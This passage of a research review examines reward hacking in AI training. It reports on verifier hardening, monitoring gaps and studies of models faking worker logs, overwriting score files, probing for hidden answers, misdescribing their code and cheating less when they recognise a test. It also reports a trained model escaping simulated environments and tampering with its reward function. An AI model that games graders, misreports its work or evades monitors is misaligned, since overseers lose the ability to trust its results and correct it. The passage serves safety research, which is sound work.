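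The hardening study tested both repairing exploits one by one and closing off a whole class of them by separating the verifier from the agent's machine. It ran all 15 rounds of repair on verifiers that still shared a machine with the agent. Against an Opus 5 attacker with descriptions of known exploits, these patches lowered the success rate from 95.4% to 82.0%. Separation alone, which is a single automatic change, lowered it to 18.3%.

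Without hints, attacks succeeded about equally often with the patches (33.3%) and with separation (30.1%), but only 12.1% of the time with both. Combining them helped most against an attacker who could read the verifier. Patches alone lowered that attacker's success rate by 6.5 points and separation alone by 3.2, but together they lowered it by 36.2. This makes sense if most verifiers could be beaten in two ways, by tampering with the grading software and by satisfying its checks with worthless output, because an attacker who can see both routes can still use one when a developer closes the other.

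Separation also requires someone to decide which files to copy to the clean machine. If the list includes a software library, the attacker's version of that library is copied too. When the researchers kept the fixer from changing the list, Opus 5 with access to the code finished at 86.6% instead of 63.1%. This structural fix needed many small corrections before it worked well.

Patches can also create new loopholes. Some SETA verifiers originally accepted a fabricated report, so the fixer made them run the submitted program and compare its results with independently calculated answers. This check was better, but it ran the attacker's code on the machine that did the grading. Later attacks used that code to call the verifier's function for finding the answers, or to replace software the verifier relied on. The fixer then had to restrict what submitted programs could do.

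In one SETA task, a series of patches ended in a structural fix. The agent had to repair a program that starts and stops other programs, called workers. The first attack faked the log entries that workers leave when they shut down, so the fixer made the verifier watch the real processes. The next attack rewrote a worker to make it easier to stop. After another repair, the attacker started impostors with the workers' names, and after a third it wrote replacements that imitated their behaviour. Each patch had led the attacker to a closer imitation, but the fourth repair removed the submitted program's permission to change the workers. Opus 5 had beaten the separated verifier on all three attempts with the code, and it failed on all three after this repair.

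Other projects have reached similar designs. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) is a benchmark of long programming projects whose developers attacked their own verifiers. After each successful attack, they added a check and tested it against that attack and the reference solutions. In one case, a submission stored earlier results and appeared to speed up an encryption function 194 times, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the input on every timed run. In another, a background process rewrote the file holding the score. The verifier now sends the score through a channel that the agent can't write to, which blocks every attack that relies on editing that file. These are good designs, but the project doesn't report how many attacks it took before they stopped working, so it provides no evidence about whether repeated repair eventually exhausts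 the loopholes.

Developers can also discard a faulty task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection, an AI company, did this when training its model Beam. The company started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million after filtering for quality and difficulty. For terminal tasks, an adversarial agent with a list of known kinds of reward hack tried to earn full marks with bad solutions, and the company removed every task where the agent succeeded. It removed more tasks when new hacks appeared in training. It also stopped running the verifier and the agent on the same machine, because that design was generally not robust to reward hacking.

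Removing a task eliminates all its loopholes, including those nobody has found, and can't make a test reject an honest solution. But it shrinks the pool of tasks, and it may remove hard-to-check tasks more often than others, leaving the model with less practice at the kind of work where checking is most needed. The remaining tasks are only those that one agent failed to hack, so this filter, like the stopping rule in the hardening study, can miss loopholes that the agent didn't find.

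On present evidence, developers should make structural fixes first wherever they can. These fixes block known exploits far more effectively than patches do, and they also work against tampering that nobody has thought of. But they can't supply a missing requirement, so developers will still need patches. If a verifier only checks that two files are identical, an agent told to copy a disk image can create a second name for the same file and pass, even on a perfectly isolated machine. Somebody has to notice that the task called for an independent copy and add a test for it.

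### How to tell whether loopholes run out

The hardening study could answer the question much better if researchers kept the set of verifiers fixed, stopped adding tasks, and continued the attacks for hundreds of rounds. In each round they would count the new exploits and record how much computing power the attacker used to find each one. Ozment and Schechter suggested in 2006 that the effort needed to find a flaw might be a better measure of security than the rate of reports, because the rate depends on how many people are looking. This effort is easy to measure with AI attackers, since researchers can use the same model and computing budget in every round.

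The effort needed to find each new exploit should rise steadily until the attacker finds nothing if the loopholes are running out, and stay roughly level if they are too numerous for repairs to matter. But the effort could also rise only because the attacker has found everything it is capable of finding. To rule this out, the researchers would bring in a stronger attacker each time the old one failed. The 271 extra bugs in Firefox show how much a stronger model can find after a weaker one has finished. If each new attacker found fewer exploits than the last, and needed more effort to find each one, that would be strong evidence that the loopholes in those verifiers are finite in practice.

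As a further check, the researchers could plant 50 loopholes, ranging from obvious to very subtle, and see how many the attackers find. An attacker that finds 48 before it stops reporting exploits deserves more trust than one that finds 20. As with Ray's planted bugs, people might plant only the sorts of loophole they already understand, so a good result would set an upper limit on confidence in the attacker.

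Finally, policies would have to train on both the original and the repaired verifiers, and people or a check that takes much more time or compute would have to judge a sample of the passing answers. A repaired verifier can pass this test with loopholes remaining if they are so hard to find that, throughout training, the policy gets more reward from doing the task than from exploiting them.

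## Whether fewer visible exploits means fewer exploits

Developers can count only the exploits they notice. The number they see depends on how often the model tries to cheat, how often a try succeeds, and how often someone catches a success. Suppose a model tries to cheat in 50% of its runs, where a run is one attempt at a task. If 80% of the tries succeed and monitoring catches 75% of the successes, the developer sees an exploit in 30% of runs. Any one of three changes would reduce that to 3%:

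| Situation | Runs with a try | Tries that succeed | Successes caught | Exploits seen | Actual exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 80% | 75% | 30% | 40% |
| Developer patches loopholes | 50% | 8% | 75% | 3% | 4% |
| Model learns not to cheat | 5% | 80% | 75% | 3% | 4% |
| Cheating gets harder to detect | 50% | 80% | 7.5% | 3% | 40% |

If cheating only gets harder to detect, exploits stay as common and their loopholes remain in the grader, like the inconspicuous ones in the illustration with 100 loopholes. Patching reduces actual exploits, but the model still tries to cheat in half its runs. If the developer moves it to new tasks with unpatched loopholes, exploits could return to 40% of runs. Undetected loopholes and a continued tendency to cheat are separate problems, with different evidence for each.

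### What monitoring misses

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters while obeying stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of models as five. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. One test was impossible to solve because of a setup error. The model taking it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

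AISI counted these attempts with a language model that reads each run, and it treats the rates as lower bounds because that monitor may miss cases. When asked about their behaviour, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating too. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning before the action that counted as cheating, because it decides how much to write. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Researchers have also found that some recent models can evade monitors.

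These results show that developers can't rely on models' self-reports. AISI tested finished models and did not compare them before and after a patch, so the results don't show that patching makes cheating harder to see.

Cheating is also hard to spot because it can be a very small part of a long run. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes 169 runs by AI research agents that Meta collected to test cheating detectors. The agents themselves cheated in 41 runs, and Meta inserted cheats into the other 128. A run contains 264 commands on average, and typically only one is a cheat. The best detector, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that falls when a detector misses cheats or flags legitimate commands. Only one other model scored above 53. Finding the exact command is harder than noticing that something is wrong with a run, so these models might do better at flagging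 runs for a person to read.

Scores alone reveal even less. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, searched for cheating in runs of OpenAI's o3. On one set of tasks, METR first inspected runs with unusually high scores. It then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating, and found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed. On another set, no score could exceed 1, so METR couldn't look for unusually high scores and had a model read the runs instead. Under pass/fail grading, a successful exploit gets the same score as an honest solution.

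### When a policy stops making the mistakes an audit needs

A developer can also look for loopholes by auditing the verifier, comparing its scores with trusted verdicts on the policy's latest answers. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show that one natural form of this audit becomes less informative as the policy improves. They study tasks with two requirements and a verifier, usually a neural network, that scores only one of them. On school arithmetic problems, for example, the final answer must be right and in a box, but the verifier scores only whether it is in a box.

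The audit pairs each successful answer with each failed one and measures how often the verifier gives the success a higher score, counting a tie as half. The result, called the AUC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Some failed answers break the rule about boxes, while others have a box but the wrong number. If $q$ is the share of failures that have a box, then

$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

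$A_{\text{own}}$ is the verifier's score on answers without a box, the error it is designed to detect. $A_{\text{cross}}$ is its score on boxed wrong answers, which are outside its purpose. Even a perfect box checker scores 0.5 on those, because both answers in each pair have a box, so they tie.

Before training, the share $q$ of failed answers with a box was 16%, and the verifier's AUC was 0.92. The policy then learned to box nearly everything, which raised $q$ to 96% and lowered the AUC to 0.51. The verifier still ranked 99.5% of pairs correctly when the failed answer had no box. A perfect checker's AUC is $1 - q/2$, so it would have fallen almost as far, from 0.92 to 0.52. With $q$ this high, an AUC of 0.51 is compatible with any value of $A_{\text{own}}$ from 0 to 1, so the audit could not show whether the checker was perfect or useless.

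The audit result can even be higher for the worse of two verifiers. On another task, it was 0.515 for a perfect verifier and 0.532 for an imperfect one, because the imperfect verifier's scores contained a little information about the other requirement.

A developer who sees the AUC fall may retrain the verifier on the policy's latest answers, but those contain few examples of the mistake the verifier needs to recognise. Cieślak and Łubiński examined this with ECG data, which record the heart's electrical activity. Before training, 13% of the sets of answers from a Llama model contained no answers that broke the requirement they studied. After training, this was true of every set they could evaluate. Retraining the verifier on recent answers, labelled by whether they succeeded at the whole task, made it worse at recognising the missing mistake in answers from other sources. Answers chosen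 with its help then broke the requirement more often. Keeping examples of the mistake in the retraining data prevented the damage.

A patch can create the same shortage of examples. Once a verifier rejects lookup tables and the policy stops writing them, the developer can no longer tell from the policy's latest answers whether the patch works. The developer has to keep some old lookup tables and test the verifier on them. A written rule will still reject those tables after a year without new ones, as long as nobody edits it, but a neural network may stop rejecting them if the developer retrains it only on recent answers. An audit of recent answers can therefore mislead developers about both kinds of grader, but the routine response to it is more likely to damage a learned one.

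Cieślak and Łubiński's result applies to the specific cycle they studied, and they don't claim that any company runs exactly that cycle. A developer who labels each requirement separately and audits the verifier against those labels avoids the problem.

### Searching for answers that are not there

If closing loopholes doesn't make models less willing to cheat, they should keep trying even where cheating can't work. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models unfamiliar problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find it anyway. They searched the project's history for the official fix, inspected Git's stored data directly, and searched the file system for a newer copy of the source code or the hidden tests. Most attempts were on the hardest problems, and models differed in how often they tried and how far they went.

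The environment had cut the success rate of these attempts to zero without reducing their number. The Qwen Team saw something similar when its agent kept searching Git histories even though the team had removed later commits from them.

Gui argues that models learned this behaviour in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, since projects such as *Maco-RL* have found answers in the places these models searched. But Gui didn't vary the models' training, so the study can't establish the cause. Programmers often read a project's history for good reasons, and an agent stuck on a hard problem might search the disk even if training had never rewarded that. To settle this, researchers have to train models with and without exploitable graders.

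### Whether cheating carries over to new exploits

The research group EleutherAI built a set of about 750 coding problems to study reward hacking. The set has 26 types of exploit, each with its own faulty verifier, and one secure verifier meant to resist them all. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning produced much less cheating than expected. The group tried many variations, mainly with models of 8 and 14 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, but the models learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one example run, the gap between the faulty and secure verifiers' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and much of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed. So a model can train against a verifier with a loophole for a whole run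 without learning to cheat.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of cheating that covered 13 of the exploit types, and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to find new exploits, but only GPT-OSS had become much more likely to use them unasked. If a developer had patched the first 13 exploits after this training, GPT-OSS would still have been prone to using others.

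Fine-tuning on prepared examples is an artificial way to teach a model to cheat, so these figures don't predict the effect of a faulty verifier in ordinary training. They do show that the spread of cheating depends heavily on the model.

In a more realistic experiment, Anthropic trained a model in its large Opus class on 80 of its own environments, each of which had either been exploited by a model in a real training run or been found exploitable in a quality review. Anthropic then put the model in simulated scenarios, some of them based on real security incidents, in which another language model made up the result of every action. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other simulated systems, including some that belonged to outsiders. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on making biological weapons to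 satisfy a grader.

Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the extra training caused the change. A copy trained for just as long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would be an even closer comparison, because it would separate the effect of the loopholes from the effect of more training on those tasks.

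All 80 environments in the experiment were exploitable, a far higher share than in a normal training run, so the results can't show how much cheating a few loopholes that survive patching would cause. Anthropic also reports that training environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking, so a model's readiness to cheat isn't necessarily permanent.

A model's readiness to cheat can also change without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted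 cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Testing agents alone may therefore greatly underestimate how often the same models would cheat in a team.

### Whether readiness depends on the kind of grader

Training against a learned grader could also make a model ready to cheat. OpenAI describes reward-seeking as behaviour in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes that grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a grader used in evaluations, or a monitor. OpenAI also says that partly trained versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader rewards, without special prompting. A model that has learned to reason this way could do so about a unit test or a judge.

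Exploiting automatic tests and exploiting learned graders give a model different kinds of practice. To cheat on a coding task, an agent may have to read test files, search a project's history and experiment with the grading software, all of which could help it cheat on the next task. The policy that exploited a learned grader by answering every question with "Thought Process:" only had to repeat two words, which would not help it pass a unit test. Exploits of learned graders therefore probably leave narrower habits, unless the model has worked out why they succeed.

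Rogero describes a case at OpenAI that fits this expectation, in which a quirk of a learned reward model became a habit that spread across several models. Such a habit can spread without any model searching for loopholes.

Claude Mythos Preview's notes to "the reviewer" are harder to classify. Anthropic thinks the habit began on tasks whose prompts mentioned a reviewer. On other tasks, the model addressed a reader who might not exist, much as the models in Gui's study searched for answers that weren't there. The habit probably came from a learned grader, since such notes could influence a judge but hardly a unit test.

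The training experiments don't show whether only written checks make a model readier to cheat, because EleutherAI studied exploits of code verifiers and Anthropic's model learned from 80 environments at once. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model against a faulty test suite and another against a faulty judge until both cheat equally often, then give each copy new tasks with both kinds of grader. If only written checks have this effect, the copy trained against the judge should cheat no more on the new tasks than the original model.

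### Low rates in the newest models

Recent tests suggest that some of the newest models do not cheat often, though we would expect them to if training against imperfect graders always left a strong readiness to cheat. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 6 December 2026) reports a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The finding comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, measured how often each model cheated in each scenario, and averaged the results. It keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

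The table gives some of the results. The rates for the two Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the rest come from the tracker itself.

| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
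| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts more than exploits of automatic tests as cheating. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) says that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

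A low average can also hide frequent cheating in one scenario. A model that cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. If it cheated in every run of that scenario, it would average 4%, about the same as the two Claude models.

### What could explain the low rates

One explanation is that better graders gave these models fewer chances to learn cheating. Anthropic's deliberately trained model makes this credible, but it doesn't show how much of the low rate comes from better graders.

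Better training of the model itself could have the same effect. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls. This is a developer's account of its own model, but AISI's results give some independent support for the idea that training matters. AISI found no clear trend between capability and the rate of attempted cheating, and concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal. The lack of a clear trend also makes it less likely that the newest models cheat less simply because they are more capable and find the tasks easier.

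The third possibility is that the models cheat less when they recognise a test, or cheat in ways that graders miss. Tentative experiments by the LessWrong user peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, give some evidence of both. In one environment designed to tempt models, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same statement had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

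Fable 5.2 may have avoided shortcuts because it took the line as a hint that people did not want them. Even so, a developer could not use a low rate of shortcuts in an obvious test to predict how the model behaves without the hint.

Some of Fable's cheating was also easy to overlook. At first, peralice thought the grader had flagged several runs by mistake, because Fable's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. But the code used different numbers from the ones Fable had described, and the difference mattered. Fable also cheated on a separate task whose grader had known flaws. peralice thinks Fable exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does.

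Undetected cheating is unlikely to account for most of the gap between models in Gray Swan's results. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gray Swan would have to be missing nearly 99% of its cheating, even in scenarios where cheating leaves evidence such as a deleted file. A more serious possibility is that models cheat less because they recognise the tests. Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often without the line about a benchmark. If the same ratio applied to its 4.1% rate in Gray Swan's results, it would cheat in about 20% of tasks it didn't recognise as tests, which is still far below the rates of the worst models. The ratio comes from one model in one environment, so this estimate is rough. The newest models probably do cheat less, but by an uncertain amount.

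### Measurements that would tell the explanations apart

To find out how much cheating goes unnoticed, researchers need a record that doesn't depend on a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable loopholes to Terminal Bench tasks, so that the environment itself can identify a model that uses one. Researchers could compare this record with what a monitor flags in the same runs. If the environment records cheating in 10% of runs and the monitor flags 1%, the monitor misses most of the cheating. Tasks with no honest solution offer another check, because any pass must come from an exploit or a grading error.

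They would also run each task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work. A model that has learned not to cheat should behave much the same in both. If a model cheats mainly in the second, the published rates are too low. The number of runs also matters because, by the rule of three, a model that never cheats in 125 runs could still have a true rate as high as 2.4%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 runs without cheating.

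Telling better graders from better training of the model requires a developer's cooperation. Starting from one early version of a model, the developer could train four copies:

| | No training against cheating | Training against cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Old graders | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
| Repaired graders | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |

All four copies would then attempt the same new tasks, with loopholes that none had encountered in training. If copy 3 cheats much less than copy 1, repairing the graders alone made a large difference. If copy 2 cheats much less than copy 1, training the model helped even with faulty graders. Copy 4 would show how much the two measures help together. The researchers would have to count failed attempts as well as successful ones, since a copy that often tries to cheat and fails still tends to cheat.

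EleutherAI plans to use its problems to investigate whether removing easy exploits, but not difficult ones, stops cheating from emerging. If models learn to cheat on easy loopholes and then move on to harder ones, removing the easy ones early may prevent them from learning to cheat. If models find the difficult loopholes anyway, the developer will see less cheating at first and then face exploits that are harder to catch. A secure verifier that runs alongside the faulty one, without affecting the reward, could show during training which of these is happening.
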